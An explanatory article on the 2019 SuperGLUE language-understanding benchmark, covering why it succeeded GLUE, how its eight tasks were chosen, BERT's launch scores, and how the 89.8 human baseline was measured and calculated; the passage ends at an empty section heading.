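# The SuperGLUE benchmark: its 2019 design and its human baseline

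## Why GLUE needed a successor in 2019

SuperGLUE is a set of eight English language-understanding tasks for comparing computer systems. Alex Wang, Yada Pruksachatkun, Nikita Nangia, Amanpreet Singh, Julian Michael, Felix Hill, Omer Levy and Samuel Bowman released it in 2019 with a public leaderboard and a human baseline of 89.8 out of 100. Six of these researchers had published its predecessor, GLUE, only a year before. They replaced GLUE because language models had improved so fast that its scores could hardly distinguish the best models from people.

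### Nine tasks and one number

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, data and scoring rules that lets researchers compare systems on equal terms. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) from nine existing datasets, reasoning that the field had already accepted these as hard and interesting. In each task, a system receives one sentence or a pair of sentences and must produce a label, or in one case a number. Several tasks test textual entailment, judging whether one text gives good reason to accept another. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?*, a sentence reporting that President Trump has landed in Iraq to begin a seven-day visit entails that he is on an overseas visit.

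To get a GLUE score, a team trains its system on labelled examples, runs it on test examples whose answers the organisers keep hidden, and uploads the output to a website. Because the answers are hidden, the team cannot keep adjusting its system until it fits the test. The website scores each of the nine tasks, and the average of those scores decides the system's place on the leaderboard. The tasks have equal weight, which mattered a good deal in 2019 because WNLI, a pronoun task with 146 test examples, counted as much as a task with 391,000.

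A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people gets on a benchmark under a stated procedure. Headroom is the gap between the best model's score and that baseline. GLUE had no human baseline for its nine tasks when it appeared in April 2018, and this seems not to have bothered anyone, because models were doing badly.

### How fast the scores rose

When GLUE launched, Wang and colleagues wrote that solving it was "beyond the capabilities of current models and methods". Their best system reached 70.0. Pretraining changed this. A pretrained network first learns from a very large body of ordinary text, typically by predicting missing or following words, and is then fine-tuned, or trained further on the examples of one task. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) traces the scores from 63.7, for the strongest baseline that had neither pretraining above the level of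 single words nor joint training on several tasks. ELMo, an early pretrained model, raised the score to 66.5. OpenAI's GPT reached 72.8 in June 2018, and in October Google's BERT, which predicts masked words from the text on both sides of them, reached 80.2.

| Date | System | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Strongest baseline without pretraining | 63.7 |
| April 2018 | ELMo-based model | 66.5 |
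| June 2018 | GPT | 72.8 |
| October 2018 | BERT | 80.2 |
| February 2019 | MT-DNN | 82.7 |
| Early May 2019 | Best system on the leaderboard | 83.8 |
| 6 June 2019 | MT-DNN, improved | 87.6 |
| July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 |

Some of these figures differ by a few tenths between papers (BERT also appears as 80.5), but the trend is the same. The February entry is Microsoft's MT-DNN, a version of BERT trained on several tasks together (Liu, He and colleagues, 2019, *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*).

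BERT's score surprised Bowman. He told Quanta Magazine that on many tasks it came close to what he and his colleagues had thought was the limit of performance. But nobody had measured that limit. In February 2019, Bowman and Nangia, then his doctoral student, added a human score to GLUE.

### What crowdworkers scored on GLUE

Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, hired crowdworkers without specialist training through Hybrid, an online platform similar to Amazon's Mechanical Turk that pays per item. For each task, workers read a short page of instructions and practised on 20 examples from the development set, the part of the data whose answers are public. After every five examples, they could check the gold labels, the answers that the dataset counts as correct. Workers who got less than 65% right could not continue.

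Nangia and Bowman deliberately set a low pass mark for the practice round because they wanted only to encourage a reasonable effort. The round could not reliably screen workers, who could change their answers after looking at the gold labels.

The workers then labelled 500 random test examples per task, except on WNLI, where they labelled 145. Pay in this phase averaged about $17 an hour. Five workers judged each example, and Nangia and Bowman took the majority vote as the human answer. On the one task with a numeric answer, they averaged the five ratings instead. Because the website scores only complete test sets, they sent the results to GLUE's organisers privately.

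People scored 87.1 on GLUE. The table compares this with the May 2019 scores of BERT and MT-DNN, which Nangia and Bowman call BigBird. For tasks with two metrics, the table gives their average, as GLUE does.

| Task | What it asks | Training examples | People | BERT | MT-DNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this an acceptable English sentence? | 8,500 | 66.4 | 60.5 | 65.4 |
| SST-2 | Is this film-review sentence positive? | 67,000 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 95.6 |
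| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | 83.6 | 87.4 | 89.7 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | 7,000 | 92.7 | 87.1 | 89.3 |
| QQP | Do two Quora questions ask the same thing? | 364,000 | 70.0 | 80.7 | 81.2 |
| MNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neither? | 393,000 | 92.4 | 86.3 | 87.7 |
| QNLI | Does this sentence answer the question? | 108,000 | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.8 |
| RTE | Entailment or not? | 2,500 | 93.6 | 70.1 | 85.1 |
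| WNLI | Does the pronoun refer to this noun? | 634 | 95.9 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| **Average** | | | **87.1** | **80.5** | **83.9** |

The overall averages make the remaining headroom look larger than it was, because by late May essentially the whole human lead over the best model came from one task, WNLI. Both models score 65.1 on WNLI, which is what a system gets by always giving the more frequent answer. On the other eight tasks, MT-DNN averages 86.2 and people average 85.9. That difference is too small to rely on, especially as MT-DNN's QNLI score comes from a revised test set.

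Several research teams had treated WNLI as broken. Sentences from its training data reappear in the development set with the opposite answer, so a system that memorises them does worse than chance there. But people scored 95.9, which suggests that the test itself makes sense. Nangia and Bowman thought the task revealed a real weakness in neural networks, which had few examples to learn from and no superficial cues to exploit.

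### Where BERT outscored people

BERT scored higher than the annotators on MRPC, QQP and QNLI. The gap was widest on QQP, where its cause is also easiest to see. The annotators had 20 examples and a page of instructions, while BERT had 364,000 examples. Nangia and Bowman also found it hard to write instructions that matched the gold labels, because they had no access to the material the dataset's makers had used.

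The printed examples support this. The dataset counts "How do you prepare for a job interview?" as the same question as one about preparing for a *first* job interview. Yet it counts a question about which countries offer Indian students free education as different from one that asks about European countries and university education. A careful reader could defend either policy. Scoring well requires knowing which policy the labels follow in each kind of case, which a model can learn from hundreds of thousands of examples but a person cannot learn from 20.

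To check this explanation, Nangia and Bowman kept only the test examples on which all five workers agreed. This removed questions that the instructions didn't clearly cover, but also questions that were simply hard, so they scored BERT on the same subset. BERT had learned the labelling habits from data, so it should gain only from the removal of hard questions. The human score rose from 87.1 to 93.7 and BERT's from 80.5 to 83.5, which widened the gap from 6.6 points to 10.2. People moved ahead of BERT on MRPC and QNLI. They still trailed on QQP, but by 3.5 points instead of 10.7.

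The wider gap supports the idea that vague guidelines had lowered human scores, but it probably overstates the effect. The filter selects examples by how much the annotators agreed, not by how confident BERT was. Because a unanimous vote is more likely to be right than a three-to-two vote, some of the wider gap would appear even with perfect instructions.

Nangia and Bowman also tested BERT with less training data. Fine-tuned on at most 5,000 examples per task, it scored 75.8. With 1,000 it scored 70.7, and with 500 it scored 68.5. At the two lower limits, it scored below people on both MRPC and QQP. The decline was most visible on MNLI, the largest dataset, where its score fell from 86.3 to about 62 with 500 examples.

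QNLI barely followed the pattern, as BERT still scored 85.7 on it with 500 examples. Nangia and Bowman suggest this is partly because QNLI's sentences come from English Wikipedia, which was also part of BERT's pretraining text.

Even 500 examples is 25 times what the workers saw. But the workers brought a lifetime of English and could read instructions, so neither comparison puts the two on an equal footing. The runs do show that BERT's closeness to the human score depended on large amounts of labelled data for the particular task. The ordinary results on RTE and MNLI also show this. Both test entailment, and people do about equally well on them, but BERT scored 16.2 points lower on RTE, which has 2,500 training examples, than on MNLI, which has 393,000.

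### Why 87.1 was a conservative estimate

Nangia and Bowman's subtitle describes their estimate of human performance, 87.1, as "conservative", meaning that people could do better. Their annotators were not experts, had little practice and worked from guidelines that sometimes failed to capture what the labels required.

On CoLA, the crowdworkers can be compared directly with linguists. An earlier study, which also used a majority vote, had five linguistics PhD students label 200 examples. They scored 71.3, while the crowdworkers scored 66.4. (Both figures are correlations with the gold labels, multiplied by 100, not percentages of correct answers.) MT-DNN was one point behind the crowdworkers and almost six behind the linguists, so the remaining headroom depended on which group served as the human baseline. The instructions may also have contributed to the difference between the groups, since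 the crowdworkers had to decide whether a native speaker had produced the sentence, which only roughly approximates the grammatical judgement that linguists make.

Taking the majority answer of five people tends to raise the human score above that of a typical person working alone, because individual mistakes cancel out. The 87.1 is a cautious estimate of what well-prepared people can do, but it quite possibly overstates what a single crowdworker can do after seeing 20 examples.

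### The launch, from May to December 2019

Wang and colleagues posted the first SuperGLUE preprint on 2 May 2019. The best GLUE score was then 83.8, and they wrote that models had come close to the human score of 87.1. They had already finished an open call for task proposals, planned a public trial for May, and meant to freeze the benchmark in July. The preprint's results table covered six tasks, two fewer than the final benchmark.

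Work on SuperGLUE was well under way before any model had outscored people on GLUE. It started early because only 3.3 points of headroom remained, and MT-DNN and its rivals were still improving. Bowman told Quanta Magazine that Microsoft and Alibaba had been overtaking each other week by week that spring.

Microsoft's improved MT-DNN passed the human score on 6 June, five weeks after the preprint, with an average of 87.6. Microsoft credited the gain mainly to a new WNLI method that compares the meaning of the pronoun with that of each noun it might refer to. The method raised the WNLI score from 65.1 to 89.0, which amounts to roughly 35 more correct answers. Because the overall score averages nine tasks, this added about 2.7 points to it, and without them the model would have stayed near 85.

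In July, Wang and colleagues revised the SuperGLUE preprint. By then XLNet had the best GLUE score, 88.4, which was 1.3 points above the human score, and they wrote that models had surpassed non-expert humans. SuperGLUE was proposed before this happened, though someone who read only the revised version could think it was a response.

The revised preprint also reports results on GLUE's diagnostic set, 1,100 hand-made entailment examples that don't count towards the average. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, six language researchers averaged 0.80 on a sample of the set, while the top models scored 0.42. GLUE's average had stopped being useful for measuring progress well before models could handle everything the benchmark was meant to test.

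Facebook AI (2019) publicly announced SuperGLUE on 14 August with New York University, DeepMind and the University of Washington. By then, Facebook's own model RoBERTa had raised GLUE's top score slightly, to 88.5. The SuperGLUE talk was scheduled for 11 December at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in Vancouver (NeurIPS, *Track 3 Session 4*, 2019). In their summary, the NeurIPS reviewers predicted that SuperGLUE would have a big impact on the field, but noted possible shortcomings in its datasets and tasks (NeurIPS, 2019).

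A month before that talk, Bowman (2019) told an audience in *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models* that building another GLUE-style benchmark did not seem possible any time soon. He asked whether researchers were getting better at building models faster than at building hard tests.

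## What the eight tasks ask and how they were chosen

Wang and colleagues kept two GLUE tasks in SuperGLUE, the entailment task RTE and the pronoun task WNLI, which they renamed WSC. They found the rest through a public call that drew about 30 proposals. They checked the proposed tasks against six criteria, tested BERT and people on those that passed, and kept the ones with a wide enough gap between BERT's scores and people's.

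### Six criteria and a public call

To be included in SuperGLUE, a task had to test whether a system can understand and reason about English text. It also had to be too hard for the best systems of the day but solvable by most college-educated English speakers, which excluded tasks based on medical notes or scientific papers. A program had to be able to score the answers in a way that agrees with human judgement. Some text-generation tasks did not meet this requirement because the usual automatic metrics for generated text are unreliable.

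The remaining criteria were practical. Public training data had to exist already, since new datasets are riskier. The format had to be fairly simple so that teams would not design a special architecture for each task. SuperGLUE still allows whole paragraphs as input, while GLUE allowed at most sentence pairs. The licence had to let researchers use and redistribute the data.

None of the six criteria specifies which abilities a test of language understanding should cover. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) objects to this, arguing that the tasks are a sample of what language researchers found interesting at the time, filtered by licences and formats, and not a systematic map of linguistic skills. Its examples of neglected skills are negation and pragmatics (what speakers convey beyond the literal words). The pragmatics example fits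 GLUE better than SuperGLUE, since at least one of the new tasks, CB, is largely about pragmatics. But the general objection still holds, because no theory of language explains why four of the eight tasks are question answering, two are entailment, one concerns word meanings and one concerns pronouns.

### What the filter removed

Wang and colleagues published scores for several tasks that they rejected at the last stage. Some of the scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the items a system picks out that are right) and recall (the share of the right items that it picks out).

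| Rejected task | What it asks | Metric | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-Wiki | Do two similar sentences mean the same? | Accuracy | 91.9 | 84 |
| Quora Insincere Questions | Is this question insincere? | F1 | 67.2 | 66.7 |
| Empathetic Reactions | How much empathy and distress does a reaction show? | Mean correlation × 100 | 50 | 40 |
| GAP | Which of two names does the pronoun refer to, if either? | F1 | 91.0 | 94.9 |
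| Query Well-Formedness | Is this a well-formed question? | Accuracy | 82.3 | 88.4 |
| Ultrafine Entity Typing | Does this label fit the phrase? | F1 | 55.0 | 60.2 |

BERT beat or matched people on the first three. People were ahead on the other three, but by too little to leave much room for progress. The human figures mostly come from briefly trained crowdworkers, and Wang and colleagues call them conservative, as the GLUE estimate was.

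This filter made the gap between BERT and people at SuperGLUE's launch larger than it would have been on a neutral sample of tasks. The stronger of the two BERT baselines scored on average 18.3 points below people on the eight chosen tasks. Including the six rejected tasks at equal weight reduces the average gap to about 10 points.

The filter probably also raised the human score, because it was more likely to remove a task if workers with brief instructions could not reproduce the dataset's labels. GLUE's QQP, where BERT outscored people, would have failed. A task with a low human score could stay if BERT did clearly worse. WiC, for example, stayed with a human score of 80.0. Measured scores also include some chance error, so choosing tasks by their measured gap favours those where chance raised the human score or lowered BERT's.

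A benchmark meant to drive progress needs tasks on which models can still improve, so it was reasonable to choose tasks that way. But because of that selection, the 18.3-point gap between BERT and people doesn't measure how much better people understand English in general.

### The tasks one by one

BoolQ and ReCoRD joined by July, after the May preprint, in which Wang and colleagues wrote of "seven" tasks but listed six.

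| Task | What it asks | Training examples | Test examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Does the passage answer the question with yes or no? | 9,427 | 3,245 | Accuracy |
| CB | Is the author committed to the truth of this clause? | 250 | 250 | Accuracy, macro F1 |
| COPA | Which sentence is the likelier cause or effect? | 400 | 500 | Accuracy |
| MultiRC | Which of these candidate answers are right? | 5,100 | 1,800 | F1, exact match |
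| ReCoRD | Which name from the article fills the gap? | 100,730 | 10,000 | F1, exact match |
| RTE | Does the text entail the statement? | 2,490 | 3,000 | Accuracy |
| WiC | Does the word have the same meaning in both contexts? | 5,428 | 1,400 | Accuracy |
| WSC | Does the pronoun refer to this noun phrase? | 554 | 146 | Accuracy |

Most of these sizes come from the released files. The paper gives RTE 300 test examples, but the TensorFlow and Hugging Face dataset catalogues both list 3,000, so the 300 is almost certainly a misprint. The paper also describes MultiRC's 5,100 as a count of answers, but the released training file contains 27,243 answers, so 5,100 is presumably the number of questions, each with about five candidate answers.

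BoolQ's questions come from people who typed them into Google without knowing the answer. An annotator found a Wikipedia passage that answers each one. One question asks whether the series *Designated Survivor* was filmed in the White House. The passage mentions only Toronto, so answering requires knowing that the White House is somewhere else. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) found that recognising a paraphrase was enough for fewer than 40% of the questions. "No" answers are hard for a model because the passages seldom contain a negation, so it has to infer that one positive statement rules out another. Their best model trained only on BoolQ reached 69.6% accuracy, compared with 62% for always answering "yes".

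CB, short for CommitmentBank, tests entailment with three possible answers: true, false or unknown. Each text contains a clause inside a larger sentence, and the system must decide whether the author is committed to the clause being true. Someone who says "I didn't know she had a sense of humor" accepts that she has one, while someone who asks whether a group is setting a trend leaves the matter open. The statement to be judged repeats the clause, so counting shared words doesn't help, and the answer depends on the verb, negation or question around the clause. The training set has only 250 examples. Because few examples have the answer "unknown", CB uses macro F1 as well as accuracy. Macro F1 is the equally weighted average of the F1 scores for the three answers, so a system can't score well on it by neglecting the rare one.

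In COPA, the system reads a sentence and picks the more likely cause or effect from two alternatives. For example, given that a person's body cast a shadow over the grass, it must decide whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that someone had cut the grass. Only the wrong alternative here shares a key word with the sentence ("grass"), so the system needs some everyday knowledge of causes. The dataset's creators wrote all the examples by hand, which helps explain why there are only 400 for training.

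In MultiRC, a system answers questions about a paragraph, and each question can have several right answers. In one example, Susan invites five friends to her birthday party. One of them is sick, but on the day all five turn up. The question is whether the sick friend recovered, and both "Yes" and "Yes, she was at Susan's party" are right. The story doesn't mention the recovery, so the reader has to infer it by combining sentences from different places. The task has two metrics. The first is F1 over all candidate answers, and a system that marks every answer as right scores 61.1. The second is exact match, the share of questions on which the system judges every candidate answer correctly. BERT's F1 was 70.0, but its exact match was only 24.0, since each question has about five candidate answers and one mistake makes the whole question count as wrong.

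ReCoRD presents a news article and a sentence about it with a name removed, which the system must fill in. In one example, the article reports that Puerto Rico has voted for statehood. In the sentence to complete, people can truthfully say that they "didn't vote for them", and the missing name is the US. The article may use several forms of the same name, and any of them counts as correct. Exact match requires one of those forms, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Zhang, Liu and colleagues built the dataset to require common sense, and *ReCoRD* (2018) reports that the best systems at the time were far behind people. BERT had about 100,000 training examples for this task, so a shortage of data can't explain its difficulty.

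RTE merges data from four of the annual competitions on textual entailment. In one example, the text reports that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer, and the model must decide whether it follows that Christopher Reeve had an accident. The correct answer is no, because the text gives no reason to think so, even though he did have one. A model that has learned facts about famous people can go wrong by answering from memory. RTE scores had risen from about 56%, close to chance, at GLUE's launch to 86.3% by July 2019. Wang and colleagues kept the task because they expected the last eight points or so to be hard to gain.

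WiC, short for Word-in-Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two short contexts. "Board" means meals in "room and board" and planks in a sentence about boarding up windows, so the answer is no. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018), in *WiC*, took the contexts from usage examples in dictionaries and similar resources, reasoning that lexicographers choose examples that clearly distinguish a word's meanings. The system gets no list of meanings to choose from. *WiC is Not WSD* (2026) identifies this as the main difference from older word-sense tests, because the model must work out how finely to divide a word's meanings. BERT scored 69.5, compared with 50 for guessing.

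### WSC and the effect of its format

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large (the trophy) or too small (the suitcase). As Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, any rule that ignores the changed word, such as choosing the nearest noun, gives the same answer for both sentences and is therefore right only half the time.

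Wang and colleagues turned the Winograd schemas into yes/no questions about whether a pronoun refers to a given noun phrase. In one example, Mark told Pete many lies about himself, Pete put them in his book, and "he" should have been more truthful. The system must decide whether "he" means Pete, and the correct answer is no. They also made sure that the training, development and test sets share no sentences, because shared sentences in WNLI had misled systems that memorised them.

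The 146 test questions differ from the development questions. They come from fiction, and in the May preprint Wang and colleagues described them as more straightforward, with many noun phrases but little or no ambiguity. The final paper omits this remark, though it still appears in TensorFlow's catalogue. Kocijan and colleagues note that pronoun problems collected from books lack the twin sentence, so there is no guarantee that solving them takes common sense and not just attention to sentence structure. They also think that some such problems require deeper knowledge than the schemas do, such as how a mother comforts a crying child. The test questions were not easy for BERT, which got one fewer right than a system that always answers "no".

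A few months later, Facebook's RoBERTa raised scores on this task from 64% to 89%. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, suspected that much of the jump came from how RoBERTa's developers had posed the question. SuperGLUE's organisers had chosen the yes/no format to rule out strategies that work only in multiple choice. RoBERTa's developers returned to multiple choice by using software to find the other noun phrases in the sentence and having the model choose which one best replaced the pronoun.

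Liu and colleagues, including Bowman, compared six ways of posing the question, with 60 training runs for each. Switching from the format used for SuperGLUE's baseline to the one used for RoBERTa raised accuracy on the development set by 21.1 points for RoBERTa and 10.5 for BERT. Multiple choice alone added 2 to 6 points. On the hidden test set, the switch raised RoBERTa's accuracy by less, from 80% to 86%, or about nine questions. But RoBERTa's 80% in the original format is still far above BERT's 64%, so better pretraining evidently contributed too.

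### Scoring and leaderboard rules

SuperGLUE weights every task equally in its overall score, as GLUE does, because Wang and colleagues had no fair basis for any other weighting. One question in WSC's small test set therefore affects the overall score about 68 times as much as one in ReCoRD's.

Any kind of system may enter, and teams may use a separate model for each task. They may train on almost any data, public or private. To protect the test, however, they may not use the unlabelled test questions for development or the dictionary data that would give away WiC's answers. A system must also answer each test question separately, so that it cannot, for example, compare several WSC questions about the same sentence and work by elimination. The organisers allow two submissions a day and six a month to stop teams from tuning their systems to the hidden answers. Papers on the leaderboard must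 cite the makers of the original datasets.

### Two diagnostic sets

SuperGLUE includes two further test sets that do not count towards the score. One is GLUE's diagnostic set, in which each entailment example is tagged with the kind of language or knowledge it tests. Wang and colleagues kept it because the top models still did badly on it, but they merged "contradiction" and "neutral" into "not entailment" so that models trained on RTE could be tested on it. The metric is the Matthews correlation between a system's answers and the correct labels, where 0 means guessing and 1 is perfect. Crowdworkers scored 0.77, with an accuracy of 88%, while BERT scored 0.23.

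The other set, Winogender, tests for gender bias in how systems interpret pronouns. Its 356 examples come in pairs that differ only in whether the pronoun is male or female. In a sentence about a technician, a customer and a "she" who has finished a repair, changing "she" to "he" should not change whether the system takes the pronoun to mean the technician. The gender parity score is the percentage of pairs for which the system gives the same answer both times.

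A system that gives the same answer to every question gets perfect parity, so the parity score is meaningful only when accuracy is also high. BERT, for example, had a parity score of 97.8% but an accuracy of 51.7%, about the same as guessing. People scored 99% on parity and 99.7% on accuracy. Even with high accuracy, a good parity score would not show that a model is unbiased, since Winogender tests only one form of bias and has no examples with singular "they" or other gender-neutral pronouns.

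### What BERT scored at launch

For the main machine baseline, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT's large version on each task, and it averaged 69.0. In a stronger version, BERT++, they first trained the model on a larger related dataset for four of the tasks. They used MultiNLI, the entailment data behind GLUE's MNLI task, for BoolQ, CB and RTE, and SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, for COPA. BERT++ averaged 71.5.

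| Task | Simplest guess | BERT | BERT++ | Best result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 62.3 | 77.4 | 79.0 | 80.4 |
| CB (macro F1 / accuracy) | 21.7 / 48.4 | 75.7 / 83.6 | 84.7 / 90.4 | – |
| COPA | 50.0 | 70.6 | 73.8 | 84.4 |
| MultiRC (F1 / exact match) | 61.1 / 0.3 | 70.0 / 24.0 | 70.0 / 24.1 | 70.4 / 24.5 |
| ReCoRD (F1 / exact match) | 33.4 / 32.5 | 72.0 / 71.3 | 72.0 / 71.3 | 74.8 / 73.0 |
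| RTE | 50.3 | 71.6 | 79.0 | 82.7 |
| WiC | 50.0 | 69.5 | 69.5 | – |
| WSC | 65.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 | – |
| **Average** | **47.1** | **69.0** | **71.5** | – |

The original table's caption wrongly lists CB's accuracy before its average F1, as the guessing row shows. Always guessing the most common of CB's three answers is right 48.4% of the time, which gives an F1 of 65.2 on that answer and 0 on the other two, for an average of 21.7. The caption also reverses Winogender's metrics, because the guessing row's 100.0 / 50.0 only makes sense with parity first.

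The extra training raised scores most on CB and RTE, by more than seven points each, so BERT struggled with these tasks partly because it had too few examples. The gain on COPA is 3.2 points in the table but 8 in the paper's text.

By mid-2019, published results were higher than BERT++'s on five of the eight tasks, and using them raises the average from 71.5 to 73.8. WSC, where people scored 100, accounts for about a quarter of the 18.3-point gap between BERT++ and the human baseline. Replacing BERT++'s WSC score with RoBERTa's 89% would raise the overall score by about three points.

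## How the human score of 89.8 was measured and calculated

The human baseline of 89.8 is an average of eight task scores. Wang and colleagues hired crowdworkers to measure four of them: BoolQ, CB, COPA and WSC. For RTE, WiC, MultiRC and ReCoRD, they reused scores from earlier studies that recruited different kinds of people and combined their answers in different ways.

### What the baseline measures

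A person's answer, like a model's, counts as correct if it matches the gold label, but other answers are sometimes sensible too. In ReCoRD, the gold label is the name that originally filled the gap in the journalist's sentence. Zhang and colleagues looked at the questions people got wrong and found that in many cases two names fitted the gap equally well unless the reader knew the background.

Some gold labels are wrong. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a MultiRC question about what changes an object's motion. The dataset marks "Mass of the object" as right and "The object's mass" as wrong, so nobody who answers consistently can get the whole question right.

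A human baseline also differs from agreement between annotators, which is how often people give the same answer, whether or not it matches the gold label. The organisers of the four competitions behind RTE reported agreement between 80% and 97%, while RTE's human baseline is 93.6. The two measures are easy to confuse on WiC, where four annotators matched the gold labels 80% of the time on average, and two of them agreed with each other on 80% of the 50 questions they shared.

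People can also score higher than the baseline. In *WiC*, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados call their 80% an estimate of the "upperbound" of human performance, but one of their four annotators scored 82%. They add that people who could see the dictionary's definitions would have done substantially better.

The score also depends on who takes the test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. SuperGLUE's baseline comes mostly from people who do paid tasks online and who were not chosen to represent the wider population.

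### The procedure for BoolQ, CB, COPA and WSC

Wang and colleagues recruited workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and gave them a practice phase for each task. Workers read short instructions with sample questions, could open a page of frequently asked questions, and answered up to 30 examples from the development set. After each answer, they clicked a button to see the gold label. To qualify for the real test, a worker had to complete at least five examples and score at or above the median of all workers in the practice phase.

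Those who qualified received the same instructions, then labelled test examples, this time without seeing the gold labels. Wang and colleagues randomly drew 100 test examples each from BoolQ, CB and COPA, and used all 146 from WSC. Five workers judged each example, and the majority vote became the human answer. Pay averaged $23.75 an hour in both phases, according to TurkerView, a website where workers review such jobs.

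Compared with the GLUE study, SuperGLUE's workers could practise on more examples and earned somewhat more, but they judged smaller samples, which made the scores less precise. The new pass mark is the change most likely to have raised scores. GLUE's pass mark was deliberately low, while SuperGLUE's was the median score, which can exclude nearly half of the people who try a task.

The median rule was still a rough filter. On a yes/no task, someone who guesses five answers has a 19% chance of getting at least four right, which would have been enough to qualify if the median was 80%. As in the GLUE study, some workers may also have corrected their answers after seeing the gold label. That would have raised the median and made the rule stricter for everyone else.

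Wang and colleagues report neither the medians nor the number of workers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a later reporting standard for AI model evaluations, recommends reporting the number of people in a human baseline, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them.

For CB, workers rated how certain the speaker was about a statement on a seven-point scale, from 1 (certain that it is true) to 7 (certain that it is false), instead of choosing between true, false and unknown. In the example for the midpoint, 4, the speaker can only hope that Tess has recovered from the flu and will cross the finish line, and the statement is that she crossed it. Wang and colleagues grouped the ratings into the three labels before taking the majority vote, using the same ranges as CB's creators, so two workers with slightly different ratings could still count as agreeing.

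CB's practice examples came from a part of the dataset that SuperGLUE leaves out because the original annotators disagreed too much about it, so workers practised on more ambiguous examples than they saw in the test.

### The four inherited scores

RTE's score of 93.6 comes from Nangia and Bowman's GLUE study. It is the only score taken from earlier work that was measured by nearly the same procedure as the new ones.

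For WiC, each of the four annotators labelled 100 test questions. They were not lexicographers, and they did not see a list of the word's meanings. They scored 79%, 79%, 80% and 82%, and the human score is the average. In the paper, the authors thank two people for help with the manual evaluation, so some of the annotators may have been colleagues and not crowdworkers.

For MultiRC, Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Beyond the Surface*, hired four native English speakers on Mechanical Turk. They averaged the four yes/no judgements on each candidate answer and accepted the candidate if the average passed a cut-off tuned on the development set. This gave an F1 of 81.8 over all candidates. SuperGLUE also lists an exact match of 51.9, which is not in the 2018 paper, and Wang and colleagues don't explain where it comes from. They note that MultiRC's creators released the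 test data in stages, and that both human figures come from a subset of SuperGLUE's test set.

An exact match score of 51.9 can be consistent with judging most individual answers correctly. If someone judges each of five candidate answers correctly 88% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they get all five right on only 53% of questions.

ReCoRD's human score is the only one based on a single answer per question. After two Mechanical Turk workers had checked each test question, Zhang and colleagues collected one more answer to each of the 10,000 questions and compared these answers with the gold labels. The workers who checked the questions earned an average of $3.60 an hour, less than a sixth of what SuperGLUE's own annotators earned.

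| Task | Who answered | Test questions | How answers were combined | Human score | Value in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Mechanical Turk workers who passed the practice phase | 100 | Majority of five | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| CB | Same procedure | 100 drawn | Majority of five, after grouping ratings | F1 95.8, accuracy 98.9 | 97.35 |
| COPA | Same procedure | 100 | Majority of five | 100.0 | 100.0 |
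| WSC | Same procedure | 146 (all) | Majority of five | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| RTE | Crowdworkers on Hybrid | 500 | Majority of five | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| WiC | Four non-lexicographers | 100 each | Average of individual scores | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| MultiRC | Four native speakers on Mechanical Turk | A subset | Average judgement with a cut-off | F1 81.8, exact match 51.9 | 66.85 |
| ReCoRD | One Mechanical Turk worker per question | 10,000 (all) | Not combined | F1 91.7, exact match 91.3 | 91.5 |

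Tedeschi and colleagues describe two of these studies differently. They report a majority vote over the whole MultiRC test set, which conflicts with both original papers. They also count 300 WiC questions, but four sets of 100 questions, with 50 shared between two annotators, should make 350.

On three tasks, people's scores are high partly because the datasets' creators removed questions that people found unclear. CB in SuperGLUE includes only examples with an agreement score above 0.85. For ReCoRD, workers at first answered only about 50% of the automatically generated questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues kept a test question only if both of its checkers had answered it correctly, and the next worker answered 91% of those questions correctly. WiC's creators removed pairs whose meanings were too close, and people averaged 57% on a sample of the removed pairs.

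Removing such questions makes sense because a test needs answers that people can recognise as right. But the human scores then apply only to the remaining questions, and people would score lower on an unfiltered sample.

### From eight scores to 89.8

For CB, MultiRC and ReCoRD, SuperGLUE first averages the two metrics. The eight values then add up to 718.3:

89.0 + 97.35 + 100 + 66.85 + 91.5 + 93.6 + 80.0 + 100 = 718.3

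The eight task scores average 89.79, which rounds to 89.8. The six tasks in the May 2019 preprint average 89.6 by the same method, so adding BoolQ and ReCoRD hardly changed the overall score.

The score of 89.8 combines accuracy with F1 and exact match, so it is not the percentage of questions that people answer correctly. Human scores also vary widely by task. MultiRC and WiC account for about two thirds of the gap between 89.8 and 100, and the other six tasks average 95.2.

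The human average depends on which metric SuperGLUE uses for MultiRC. The same human answers would give an average of 91.7 if MultiRC were scored by F1 alone, and 87.9 if it were scored by exact match alone. Using F1 alone would also raise the stronger BERT baseline from 71.5 to 74.4, so its gap to the human average would narrow only slightly, from 18.3 points to 17.3.

### What majority voting does to the scores

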